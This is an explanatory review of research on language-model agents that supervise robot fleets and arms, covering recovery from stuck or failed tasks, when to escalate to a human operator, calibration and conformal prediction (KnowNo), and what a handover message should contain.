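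Without replay to retire this rule, the trees produced about 500 waits over the 200 learning layouts, compared with 148 for the hand-written rules. The extra waits were most harmful when a vehicle had broken down. The robot should have called a human, but it kept renewing its wait until time ran out. With replay, all three runs retired the rule at the sixth episode. The full method correctly handled an average of 198 of the 200 layouts, compared with 194 for a version that used only the simpler check and 192 for one that stored answers without learning from either check.

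Even so, only 41% of the full method's recoveries were needed, compared with 67% of those ordered by the hand-written rules. The rules act only after a failure test is met, while the tree often acts earlier. The method ordered 552 recoveries on average and the rules 353, so if those shares hold for all recoveries, about 225 and 235 were needed. Most of the tree's extra recoveries were waits, which delayed the robot but took no operator time. Removing a recovery turned a failure into a success in only about 1% of the replays.

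A retired rule can come back. In another test, run three times, the robot drove each of eight layouts six times in a row, starting with an empty tree. The model answered 23 reports per episode on the first visit and about 1.3 from the fourth visit on. But successful runs fell from 20 of 24 on the first visit to 18 on every later one. The failures came from three layouts with gates, where the robot kept waiting behind pedestrians. Replay retired the waiting rule in eight of the nine runs on those layouts, but the model tended to give the same answer again, and in two runs it re-taught the retired rule on the next visit.

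The robot stopped relying on the model before it had learned to handle the gates. One remedy would be to have a person review each retired rule before it can return to the tree. The full method retired about three rules in 200 layouts, so the reviews should add little work.

### StuckSolver

Road vehicles can also get stuck behind obstacles that a human driver would deal with easily. In June 2023, illegally parked cars on a narrow street in Austin held up two of the company Cruise's driverless cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* examines the incident and the difficulty of the remote assistant's job.

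Bao and Li (2025), in *Large Language Model-assisted Autonomous Vehicle Recovery from Immobilization*, wanted cars to resolve more of these situations themselves. Their system, StuckSolver, adds GPT-4o to a car's driving software. If the car stays below 5 km/h for more than a second before reaching its destination, StuckSolver treats it as possibly stuck. The model receives a front-camera image and the distances and speeds of nearby objects. It first checks whether the car has a good reason to be stationary, such as a red light or a pedestrian crossing. If it finds none, it chooses from the manoeuvres the driving software offers and can request a new route. Its plan then replaces the software's decision.

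In one example, the model identified a red light and pedestrians as the reason the car had stopped, and did nothing. In another, the open door of a parked car blocked the lane, and the model selected a lane change. It can also follow a passenger's instructions, such as to overtake two cyclists.

Bao and Li tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 220 short routes that each contain one difficult situation. The driving score is based on the share of the route completed and a penalty for infractions. A route is successful only if the car finishes in time without breaking a traffic rule.

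| System | Driving score | Success rate | Approximate successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original driving software | 48.70 | 18.21% | 40 |
| With StuckSolver | 65.23 | 36.32% | 80 |
| With StuckSolver and human guidance | 70.89 | 50.01% | 110 |

StuckSolver doubled the number of successful routes, but the original software was a simple rule-based driver. A better driver would probably leave StuckSolver fewer easy problems to solve. The *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, which covers the same set of routes, lists a top driving score of 89.07.

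The guidance came from the researchers, who watched the car and gave instructions when they thought these would help. They did this on about 15% of routes, or roughly 33, and about 30 more routes succeeded. A short, well-timed instruction can evidently be very useful. In a real taxi, though, the passenger would have to give the instructions, which is part of the operator's job, and in an empty taxi there would be no one to give them.

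The low threshold is a concern in ordinary traffic because every red light and slow queue would meet it. The model would have to decide correctly, many times a day, that nothing was wrong. A mistake could send the car into another lane, which is more serious than a false alert in a control room. Each query also takes about 2.8 seconds, so the car's own controller would need to check that the lane is still clear before the car starts to move.

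### How many human calls either system avoids

Neither study measured an operator's work. In the Chalmers simulation, a call to a human ends the episode, so it records neither handling time nor whether the robot could have continued afterwards. Its results allow a rough count of how many robots would have needed a person.

Without any recovery, all 20 robots in the held-out test would need a person. Two of the layouts have no way through, so they need a person regardless of the supervisor. The hand-written rules timed out on two layouts, so two to four robots would need a person, depending on whether those were the impassable ones. The range for the learned tree is also two to four in two of its runs, and two to three in the other. Supervision could therefore avoid 16 to 18 of the 20 calls to a person, but the hand-written rules achieve nearly all of that without a language model.

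A fleet that already uses such rules should count only the additional saving. If its machines freeze n times an hour, the rules settle a share a of those cases, and the agent would settle a share b, the calls avoided per hour are

$$n(b-a)$$

With ten freezes an hour, raising the recovery rate from 80% to 85% saves one call every two hours. A vendor who compared the agent with no recovery could claim that it saves 8.5 calls an hour.

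The number of recoveries is an even worse guide. The two Navigation2 robots made about seven recoveries an hour with no language model, so a recovery by a new agent doesn't necessarily avoid a call. In some of the STRANDS recoveries, the robot asked a bystander for help, which moves the work to someone the control room doesn't pay or count.

A low number of calls can also hide failures. In the held-out test, none of the wrong endings from the rules or the learned tree was a needless call to a human. That is encouraging for operators, but a robot that waits behind a broken-down vehicle until its time runs out makes no call either, and someone still has to go and find it. The proportion of cases that need a person is also artificial, because the software that generates the layouts put those cases there. It was 2 of 20 in the held-out layouts and 28 of 100 in the unseen ones.

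StuckSolver's results provide even less evidence of how many operator calls it avoids. Bao and Li don't report how often the cars got stuck or how many of them the model freed, and a route can fail because of a traffic violation unrelated to being stuck. The best result also required researchers to watch the car throughout, which is more work than answering requests from a queue. To estimate the calls avoided, they would need to test the same cases of stuck cars with a fleet's existing recovery methods, then with StuckSolver, and count how many still need an operator each time.

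## Recovering from failed manipulation tasks

A robot arm moves things as it works, so a mistake can leave the task harder than it was at the start, whereas a mobile robot that stops in an aisle usually leaves the aisle unchanged. If the arm knocks over a cup, it can't fill the cup until the cup is upright again. When the arm can't stand the cup up itself, a person has to take control of the arm or walk over and fix the scene by hand.

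### Why an arm can't continue after its own mistake

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action policies, which learn mainly by imitating recordings of people completing a task without mishap. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace two kinds of failure to these recordings.

Some failures leave the objects ready for another attempt, but the policy misjudges its progress. If the arm in the recordings always holds a cup when it reaches the shelf, the policy can learn to treat the arm's position as proof of progress. When the gripper misses the cup, the arm may still go to the shelf and open its empty gripper. Other failures disturb the scene, for example by knocking over a cup. A policy that learned from recordings without toppled cups has no example of how to stand one up.

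In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies on a cheap real robot arm and saw policies carry on after a failed grasp. π0.5 recovered from 31% of its failures, and the much smaller SmolVLA recovered from 3%.

A policy can score high on standard tests and still recover poorly from failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,178 simulated scenes in which policies had actually failed. The policy OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.6% of a standard set of tasks, but only 15.6% when it started from failed scenes from the same set. It succeeded in 41% of the scenes that only required another try, and in 9% of those where it first had to clear away something unrelated to the task. The harder scenes more often came after repeated attempts, which suggests that a policy left to keep trying can make recovery harder.

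One remedy is to train models on recordings of people repairing failed scenes, but *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) points out that these recordings are expensive to collect. They may also help less than expected. When the LIBERO-RECOVER researchers added human repairs to OpenVLA-OFT's training data, its score rose only from 15.6% to 17.8%.

Zhao and colleagues treat two kinds of failure separately. They train the policy to retry from many arm positions, and they train extra "reset" skills for tasks such as standing up a cup. A language model monitors the robot and switches to a reset skill when one is needed. In four simulated task settings, average success was 60.5% for the original policy, 70% with the retry training, and 73.5% with both the retry training and the reset skills. The retry training, which needs no supervising agent, therefore produced most of the improvement.

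The arm could reset a coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts but a coffee pod in only 24%, so it would usually fail to fix a toppled pod even after a correct diagnosis. On a real arm, the full method raised success from 25 to 30 of 40 trials on one task and from 18 to 22 of 40 on another, but differences that small could be due to chance.

### How Recova handles a failure

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recova*, give the agent a larger role and bring in a person when it fails. They used four real workstations, each with two arms and four cameras. The tasks were packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg, and drawing and discarding tiles in the game of mahjong. One policy performs the task, and a separate recovery policy repairs the scene. The supervising agent, which uses Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, decides which policy should act.

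Suppose the robot lets go of a ring at an angle and it catches on the tip of the peg. Recova then goes through four steps:

1. **Monitor.** Before the first attempt, the agent writes down what a finished task looks like, in this case four rings on the peg in size order. Every 20 seconds the robot holds still while the agent checks whether it has finished.
2. **Detect.** Every 10 seconds the agent compares two recent snapshots with a picture of the starting scene. It decides whether to step in and whether the scene is still intact, and it names a repair, such as "push the stuck ring down".
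3. **Decide.** If the recovery policy has learned that repair, it gets up to 50 seconds to carry it out. Otherwise a display at the station turns red, and an operator takes over the arms and demonstrates the repair.
4. **Verify.** The agent compares the scene with the starting picture again. Objects need not be in exactly the same places, as long as the task can go ahead. The arms then return to their home position and the task policy starts a new attempt. If the recovery policy runs out of time, the operator does the repair.

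The agent calls the operator immediately if the task policy has stalled but the scene is intact. A robot that keeps missing an undamaged ring therefore takes up the operator's time, although this is the easiest failure to recover from. After two consecutive interventions on the same task, the operator demonstrates the whole task, so the robot can't alternate endlessly between failure and repair.

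A detection check takes a median of 4.5 seconds, so a ring that gets stuck just after a check may go more than 14 seconds without a response. The task policy keeps moving the arms in the meantime. A simpler monitor can be faster and more accurate. *CARE* (2026) compared its own monitor, which tests the 3D positions of objects, with one based on the older model GPT-4.1. The 3D monitor was accurate 93.8% of the time and took 0.24 seconds, while the GPT-4.1 monitor was accurate 71.4% of the time and took 3.40 seconds.

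Liu and colleagues don't report how often Recova's checks were wrong. Errors would affect more than the attempt being checked, because every automatic repair that passes the final check becomes training data for the recovery policy.

The task policy trains on human demonstrations of the task and on its own successful runs, while the recovery policy trains on human demonstrations of repairs. This is a form of DAgger, a training method in which an expert shows the robot what to do in situations that result from the robot's own actions. The agent can use a new repair only after retraining, which took one to three hours per stage on eight data-centre processors.

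To reduce the demonstrations needed, a second, code-writing agent built simulated copies of the workstations. It attempted the tasks there, studied what went wrong and developed 25 repairs, without anyone having to keep resetting real rings and pencils. But a simulation can't cover every failure. *ReCoVLA* (2026) describes a system that also uses a vision-language model to choose among trained recoveries. The system reached 61.7% success on physical robots but calls no recovery for failure types missing from its training. Recova passes such failures to a person and can learn from the answer.

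### What retraining and recovery each contributed

The table gives the number of successes in 20 real-robot trials of each task.

| System | Pencil box | Stack rings | Draw tile | Discard tile | All 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 19 (23.8%) |
| After retraining | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 62 (77.5%) |
| Retrained, with recovery skills | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 70 (87.5%) |

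Retraining added 43 successes and the recovery skills added eight. If the trials were independent, a rough 95% interval for the 10-point gain from recovery skills runs from −2 to 22 points. All four tasks improved, so the skills probably helped, but 80 trials are too few to be sure how much.

While the robots practised drawing a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of the eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of the seven episodes in the fourth.

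A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but seven episodes say little about the final rate. If people were still needed in a share q of episodes, the chance of seven in a row without a takeover would be (1 − q)⁷. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is the value of q that makes this chance 2.5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.025^{1/7} \approx 0.41$$

The true takeover rate could be as high as about 41%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 episodes in a row without a takeover.

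Recova's episode count also makes the rate look better than it is. A successful automatic repair ends one episode and the next attempt begins another, so a single job can add two episodes to the total. The count leaves out episodes that the operator discarded. Operators can pause a run and adjust the scene by hand without recording a demonstration, and it is unclear whether this counts as a takeover.

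The agent alone can't account for the fall, because the policies were learning from new data between rounds. The task policy completed one of eight episodes by itself in the first round and six of seven in the fourth, which left at most one episode in the final round for the agent to recover. Most of the fall must have come from the task policy failing less often, although the agent helped collect the data that improved it. A controlled trial would have to run the same retrained policy with and without the agent.

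### Operator time in a 14-minute session

Liu and colleagues also recorded a later session in which one operator supervised all four stations for 14 minutes. Human control took up 11% of the stations' combined time:

$$4 \times 14 \times 0.11 \approx 6.2\ \text{minutes}$$

If one person did all of this without overlap, it took 44% of their time. This is only part of the operator's utilisation, because the session record lists waiting and reset periods separately. The figure would be higher if the operator also had to reset the scenes.

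The task policy completed 22 of the session's 31 episodes. If the other nine all needed the operator, they took about 41 seconds each on average. If the recovery policy resolved some of them, the average for the rest was higher.

At 11% per station, the operator controls each robot for 6.6 minutes per hour. Nine stations would therefore occupy almost all of one person's time, and robots would often have to wait. That much human control is a lot for a fleet but reasonable for a training session, where part of the aim is to collect demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the same stations without the agent, so it is unclear how much operator time the agent saved.

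### Supervising a policy without retraining it

In RoboHarness-Zero, the robot's policy never changes, which makes the agent's contribution easier to isolate. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated kitchen tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervising a policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

In a sample of the policy's earlier failures, an estimated 43% came from bad decisions rather than clumsy movements. The robot handled the wrong object or lost track of what it had done. For example, when told to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it added one piece and started stirring. A language model should be good at catching mistakes like this.

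The policy receives the whole instruction and controls the robot by default. After every eight seconds of motion, the agent checks the current step. It counts progress if the gripper has come at least 2 centimetres closer to its target, or if the agent can see that part of the step is complete. Eight seconds without progress triggers a stall alert.

The agent first tries rewording the instruction. After two confirmed physical failures on the same step, such as missed grasps, it may move the arm itself for a limited time, using short programs it writes on the spot. It can take over sooner if the robot drops something or picks up the wrong object.

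In one episode, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board but picked up a knife. The agent changed the instruction to name the green-handled peeler, but the policy still delivered the knife. The agent then guided the gripper to the peeler and gave control back to the policy, which finished the task.

Shen and colleagues ran the policy from the same 200 starting scenes with and without the supervising agent. The policy succeeded in 115 scenes (57.5%) by itself and 141 (70.5%) with supervision. The 141 included 104 of the 115 scenes where it had succeeded alone and 37 of the 85 where it had failed. As a control, the researchers resent the original instruction every eight seconds without the agent. The policy then succeeded in 113 scenes, so repeating the instruction doesn't explain the gain.

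The gain may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 50 scenes from the main result after seeing the outcomes, and on those the agent raised successes only from 24 to 25. Across all 250 scenes, success rises from 55.6% to 66.4%. They also developed the system on episodes from 47 of the 50 tasks, and ten of the 200 test scenes had the same starting state as one of those episodes. Leaving out those ten scenes doesn't reduce the gain, but the system may still suit these tasks better than unfamiliar ones. However, the same rules added 8 to 10 percentage points for each of four other policies, though each was tested on only 50 scenes.

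Speed is a bigger obstacle to using the system on real robots. An average episode contained 57 seconds of motion and 71 requests to the language model, and waiting for answers took up 87% of the running time. If the simulator ran at the speed of a real robot, an average episode would involve more than six minutes of waiting and less than one minute of motion.

### When supervision makes a good policy worse

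An agent can interrupt a task that was going well, so its value depends on how often the policy would have succeeded anyway. Let b be the success rate without supervision, r the share of those successes that the policy keeps under supervision, and s the share of failures that the agent rescues. Supervised successes are the ones kept plus the ones rescued:

$$\text{success} = b\,r + (1-b)\,s$$

On its own, the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 policy succeeds in 115 of 200 scenes (57.5%). With the agent added, it still succeeds in 104 of those 115 (90.4%), and the agent rescues 37 of the 85 scenes where the policy had failed (43.5%). The kept successes make up 52% of all scenes and the rescues another 18.5%, for a measured success rate of 70.5%.

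With the same r and s, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would do worse with the agent than without it. In 1,000 tasks, the policy alone would succeed at 950 and fail at 50. With the agent, 859 of those successes would remain and 22 of the failures would be rescued, so the success rate would fall to about 88%. If every failed task needs a person, the operators' cases would rise from 50 to 119.

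Supervision raises success only if the rescued failures outnumber the lost successes, so that (1 − b)s is greater than b(1 − r). Solving for b gives the highest starting success rate at which supervision still helps:

$$b < \frac{s}{s + 1 - r}$$

With these rates the limit is 82%. A 95% policy would need to keep about 98% of its successes just to break even.

The agent may disturb a better policy less often, so r will probably change. The table repeats the calculation with rates from other parts of the study.

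| Source of the rates | Successes kept | Failures rescued | Result for a 95% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, all 200 scenes | 90.4% | 43.5% | 88.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, single-skill tasks only | 96.6% | 38.5% | 93.7% |
| Four other policies combined | 98.3% | 12.8% | 94.0% |

Even the more favourable rates would make a 95% policy slightly worse, though some of the losses would have happened without an agent. The control that only repeated the instruction lost 19 of the policy's 115 successes and solved 17 of its 85 failures, because the policy doesn't perform identically each time. That control also failed in all 11 scenes that the policy lost under supervision. The 88% is therefore a warning of what could happen, and a fleet's operators would need to measure r and s with their own policy before relying on a forecast.

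### What happened after the alerts

Forty-eight scenes failed both with and without the agent. The agent intervened in 46 of them but couldn't fix the problem. It raised a stall alert in 35, and some interventions came without an alert because the robot had dropped something or taken the wrong object.

Shen and colleagues looked more closely at runs supervised by a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent's intervention led to recovery in 11 of 35 failed attempts at a skill, while 22 remained unfinished and two were unclear. Astra did better in the main test. When its first intervention came directly after a recorded error, the robot later completed the affected step in 20 of 35 cases.

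Episodes succeeded more often when the agent only reworded the instruction (19 of 31) than when it took over the arm (20 of 65). The comparison is unfair to takeovers, which usually followed harder failures. But takeovers also caused new problems. In three scenes that the policy had solved by itself, the agent missed a grasp and its takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In another, the agent told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

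An alert can also come too late for any available remedy to work. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted failed simulated runs from many saved moments, much as the Chalmers researchers did with their warehouse robot. They called a moment recoverable if the robot's chance of success from there was about even or better. Of 66 failed runs by one policy, only 14 had a recoverable moment if the policy just continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also perform a fixed manoeuvre of pausing, releasing any object it held and backing away.

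In those 34 runs, the last recoverable moment came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A simple monitor that detected when the arm had stopped moving caught 88% of the policy's failures, but raised the alarm at step 133 on average. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

False alarms add a lot of work if the response is to stop the robot and reset the scene. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that a reset is equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. A failed attempt needs a reset whether or not anyone notices early, so a perfect detector saves only the time the robot would have wasted, equivalent to about 0.23 of a reset. A false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.3 resets, because someone must reset a scene that was fine and the robot must start again. In 100 attempts with about 14 failures,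 instant detection saves the equivalent of 3.1 resets. Just 2.4 false alarms among the 86 good attempts, a rate of 2.8%, would cancel that saving.

For the two main policies, the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor would still save time was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The monitor that watched for a stationary arm had a false-alarm rate of about 7% with each policy, so it would have wasted more time than it saved. Using the scripted manoeuvre instead of a full reset greatly reduced the time lost to each false alarm, but still no monitor clearly improved on running the policies without one. These results come from simulations and rely on assumed times, so the limit would be different at a real workstation. It would be higher where resets are quick, and also where a failing arm can break things, because stopping early then prevents damage as well as saving time.

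## Deciding when to call a human and what to hand over

A monitor's false alarms can waste more time than it saves, but a robot that never calls for help may wait behind a broken-down vehicle until it runs out of time. Whoever sets up a supervising agent has to decide what it should try before calling an operator and what should trigger a call. The call must also give the operator enough information to act.

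### The escalation ladder

In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a robot that has a problem first tries to recover by itself, then asks another robot for help. If no robot can help, the fleet's software tries to give the task to a different robot, and a person gets the case only if that fails too. In the paper's worked example, a robot's gripper weakens while it carries a heavy load. The robot uses up its limit of two attempts and 30 seconds, no other robot has the right ability, and the software can't reassign the job, so the case goes to the fleet's human supervisor.

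A robot that receives a request for help follows its own rules and may refuse. Another robot can take over a task only when the work is in a stable state, such as when a parcel is on a shelf. A failure gives a robot no extra permissions, so a robot that may not open a secured door on an ordinary trip may not open one to get unstuck.

Qin and colleagues set an explicit limit on time and attempts only for the robot's own recovery. A working fleet needs limits for the other steps too, because every second they use leaves less for the operator. Let W be the longest the machine can safely wait, A the longest the control room normally takes to answer, and h the handling time. The steps before the call then have to fit within

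$$t_{\text{own}} + t_{\text{peer}} + t_{\text{fleet}} \le W - A - h$$

Suppose a robot can stand in a corridor for five minutes before it causes trouble. If operators take up to two minutes to answer and one minute to help, the fleet has two minutes to try other fixes before it must call one. It might allow 60 seconds for the robot's own recovery, 40 for help from another robot and 20 for reassignment.

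The limit on recovery attempts should depend on how often they work. In the STRANDS deployments, raising the motor speed freed a robot stuck on carpet in 16 of 263 attempts. If calling a human costs $0.50, an attempt with that success rate saves an average of three cents, and even a short delay could cost more. Repeated attempts can also make things worse, as LIBERO-RECOVER suggested for robot arms.

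Qin and colleagues tested the ladder only in a simulator that passes messages between robots and injects faults, with no physics, sensor noise or real operators. In 100 runs with four robots, the simulated supervisor had to make a decision in 14% of runs with the ladder, compared with 32% when a central controller handled every failure. However, the researchers built that controller themselves, and it sent failures up without letting the robots try to resolve them first. A third system, which split each robot into several agents, needed the supervisor in 19% of runs, and the difference from the ladder's 14% could easily be due to chance.

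Removing the ladder's lower steps and sending failures straight to a human cut task success from 95% to 74%. The size of that drop depends on what the simulated human could fix, and a real operator might have rescued many of those tasks. Some of the figures also conflict. The share of failures resolved by robots alone rose to 97% in the version where robots were not supposed to attempt recovery. The abstract gives an effect size of 4.88 for this measure, while the detailed results give 1.44 and 0.48. The ladder is a sensible design, but nobody has shown how much operator time it saves.

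### What should trigger a call

Some cases should skip the lower steps. For example, a robot that has hit someone should not spend 30 seconds trying to recover on its own. A fleet can use four kinds of trigger to call a human, and each misses some cases.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grounds | Replanning finds no route | Situations that nobody listed |
| Exhausted attempts | Two retries have failed | Failures that the agent mistakes for success |
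| Estimated uncertainty | Two remedies seem about equally likely | Confident mistakes |
| Severity | A wrong action could hurt someone | Small losses that add up |

Fixed grounds for calling a human are the easiest to check. In Qin and colleagues' system, a rule can allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person for review. When two robots needed the same delivery robot at once, the rule sent the decision for review, and the simulated supervisor gave priority to the more urgent job. The Chalmers warehouse supervisor's two conditions for calling a human were also fixed.

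A limit on attempts doesn't require the agent to estimate anything, but the agent must notice its failures. If a gripper misses a cup and the arm carries on to the shelf without the agent noticing, the count of failed attempts stays at zero. Calling an operator when the agent is uncertain can catch some cases that nobody listed in advance, and calling one when an error would be severe covers dangerous cases in which the agent is confident and wrong. A fleet can use all four criteria and call an operator when any one applies.

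### When a call is worth its cost

For uncertainty, the fleet has to decide how unsure the agent must be before it calls. Let p be the probability that the agent's chosen action is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and C the cost of a call, including the time the machine stands idle. Acting has an average loss of pL. Calling costs C, assuming that the operator gets the answer right. The agent should therefore call when

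$$pL > C \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If an operator costs $30 an hour, a case that takes one minute costs $0.50. If a wrong action would cost $200, for example because a crew has to collect the robot, the threshold is 0.50/200, or 0.25%, so the agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.75% sure. If the worst result is a detour that costs $2, the threshold is 25%, and the agent can act alone if it is at least 75% sure.

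Operators also make mistakes. If an operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, and that answer causes the same loss, a call costs C + eL on average. The threshold becomes

$$p > e + \frac{C}{L}$$

If the operator has a 1% error rate, the threshold in the $200 example rises from 0.25% to 1.25%. An agent with the same error rate should then act alone, because calling the operator would add cost without reducing mistakes.

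The rule also explains why severity should sometimes override confidence. When a mistake would lose $20,000, the agent should call a human unless its error rate is below one in 40,000. Showing that the rate is that low, with 95% confidence, would take about 120,000 similar cases without a mistake. Few fleets will have that many cases of a rare and expensive failure, so the agent should call however confident it is. It should also call whenever someone could get hurt, so that nobody has to put a price on an injury.

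### Why poor calibration breaks the rule

The cost rule works only if p is right. An agent is well calibrated if it is wrong about 1% of the time in cases where it estimates a 1% chance of error.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and estimates a 0.1% chance of error in each. That is below the 0.25% threshold, so it never calls a human. If the estimate is right, it makes about ten mistakes, which cost $2,000, while calling every time would have cost $5,000. If the true error rate is 2%, it makes about 200 mistakes, which cost about $40,000, and it could not detect the problem from its own estimates. Underconfidence costs less in this example. An agent that estimated 1% when the true rate was 0.1% would call every time and spend $5,000 instead of $2,000.

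Language models have often been overconfident in robot tests. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) found that a small model had high confidence in a wrong action on every test question before they adapted it to their tasks. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that a model that reads images was overconfident when an instruction was ambiguous or the robot couldn't do the task. When they had the model reason step by step first, it often overcorrected and produced clarifying questions in nearly every case.

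A model's confidence in an answer can even depend on the order in which the options are listed. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found that GPT-3.5 favoured options labelled D and E over A and B. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a fleet's operators can find out only by comparing the models' confidence estimates with the outcomes of the fleet's own cases.

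### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind built KnowNo, a system that doesn't need well-calibrated confidence. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers. The set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses, even if the scores are poor.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for the robot. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", labels the five options with letters, and asks the model to pick one. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. KnowNo uses calibration cases with known right answers to decide which scores are high enough.

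Suppose a team has 19 such cases and wants the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The team ranks the model's scores for the 19 right answers from highest to lowest and uses the 18th as the threshold. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 18 places, and so meets the threshold, is 18/20, or 90%.

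In general, with N calibration cases and an allowed miss rate ε, the threshold τ is the score in place ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new situation x, the set is

$$C(x) = \{\,y : f(y \mid x) \ge \tau\,\}$$

where f(y | x) is the model's score for option y. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has more, the robot asks a person to choose.

For example, suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The threshold is 0.20. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot takes it without asking.

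For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest score in each sequence, so the chosen rate applies to the whole task. They used 400 calibration cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

In one test of KnowNo, a physical robot arm sorted toy food for a person whose preferences it only partly knew. The target success rate was 75%, and the arm completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule that had the same rate of correct plans, it asked at 72% of steps and in every trial. KnowNo therefore reduced the number of questions, but the arm still interrupted the person in nearly every trial.

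A weaker language model creates more work for people. In a kitchen task with an 85% success target, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with its usual model, PaLM-2L. With GPT-3.5, it still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. KnowNo keeps the error rate down by calling people more often, so a fleet operator can't judge workload from whether the system meets its target.

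### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee holds on average over new cases from the same source as the calibration cases. A robot could meet an 85% target while always failing on a dangerous type of case that makes up 5% of the total. The guarantee also assumes that the operator answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only about 76%, below the 85% target.

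Conformal prediction's guarantee no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. A new warehouse, a snowfall or a software change could cause this. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying the numerical precision at which the models ran and the setting that controls how random their output is. Both changes can shift the scores, and tests that ignored them substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use. An operator who compresses a fleet's model to save memory therefore needs to calibrate again, even if the robots do the same work.

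New sensors raise the same problem. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) looks for ways to reuse old labelled cases after such a change, because new ones can be expensive or slow to collect. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that failure detectors for vision-language-action policies are generally calibrated under the original conditions, and tries to make them more robust by training them on deliberately altered scenes.

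The chosen target rate matters as much as the method. An 85% target allows the set to miss the right answer in up to 15% of cases. If each miss leads to a $200 mistake, the average loss could reach $30 per case, while asking a human every time would cost $0.50 per case. A 99.75% target would match the cost rule's threshold but needs at least 399 calibration cases. With exactly 399, the worst one alone determines the cutoff, so the robot would probably ask very often.

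### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions by training the model for use with conformal prediction. They penalised it when a wrong action stayed in the prediction set with the right one. They tested this mainly in a simulated grid world, where a robot moves between coloured keys, balls and boxes.

With a 95% target, the original model needed help at every step. Ordinary training cut that to 12.7% of steps and the paper's method cut it to 9.7%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. Even with the paper's method, about half the missions needed a person at least once. Stricter targets also increased the need for help. The same trained model needed it at 1.0% of steps with an 85% target, 4.4% with a 90% target and 13.3% with a 96% target.

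They also tried 80 missions with a different layout and objects, without recalibrating. The robot completed 98.1% of them correctly with help, and asked for help at 6% of steps. This is encouraging, but the guarantee did not cover those missions, and results could differ in another scene.

Asking a person a question doesn't help if the robot understands the task but can't do it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes work that separates ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. Yuan and colleagues' system uses a similar distinction to decide what kind of help to request. It generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A model then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above", again with conformal prediction. If one movement remains, the robot acts. If several options remain, it asks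 a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes control of the arm and shows the robot what to do.

With the method being tested, people intervened at 6% of time steps on a real arm that had to put a cup in a bin. The rate was 10% when a person watched the arm and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement between several trained policies triggered the call. Each question counts as one time step, however long the person takes to read and answer it, so these rates can't be converted into operator time. They also leave out the time spent watching, so they may understate how useful the method is.

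### What the message should contain

Operators usually open a case without context, so the handover message should give them what they need to decide and make the question easy to find. The table gives an invented example for a delivery robot that meets scaffolding.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | Robot 212 stopped on Mill Street at 14:05. Scaffolding fills the pavement. |
| What the agent tried | Two new routes, both blocked by the same scaffolding. No nearby robot can take the parcel. |
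| What it asks | May the robot use the temporary walkway on the left? Yes, no or can't tell. |
| Time left | Four minutes, until a nearby school closes and the pavement fills. |
| Evidence | Live front camera, a still of the walkway sign and a map of both routes. |
| If nobody answers | The robot backs up to the wide part of the pavement and waits there. |

The evidence an agent hands to an operator has to include the original images or readings, because the agent's account of what happened may be wrong. If the agent has mistaken a site entrance for a public walkway, the operator may catch the mistake by looking at the photograph. The operator's answer choices should include "can't tell" so that an operator with a poor picture doesn't have to guess.

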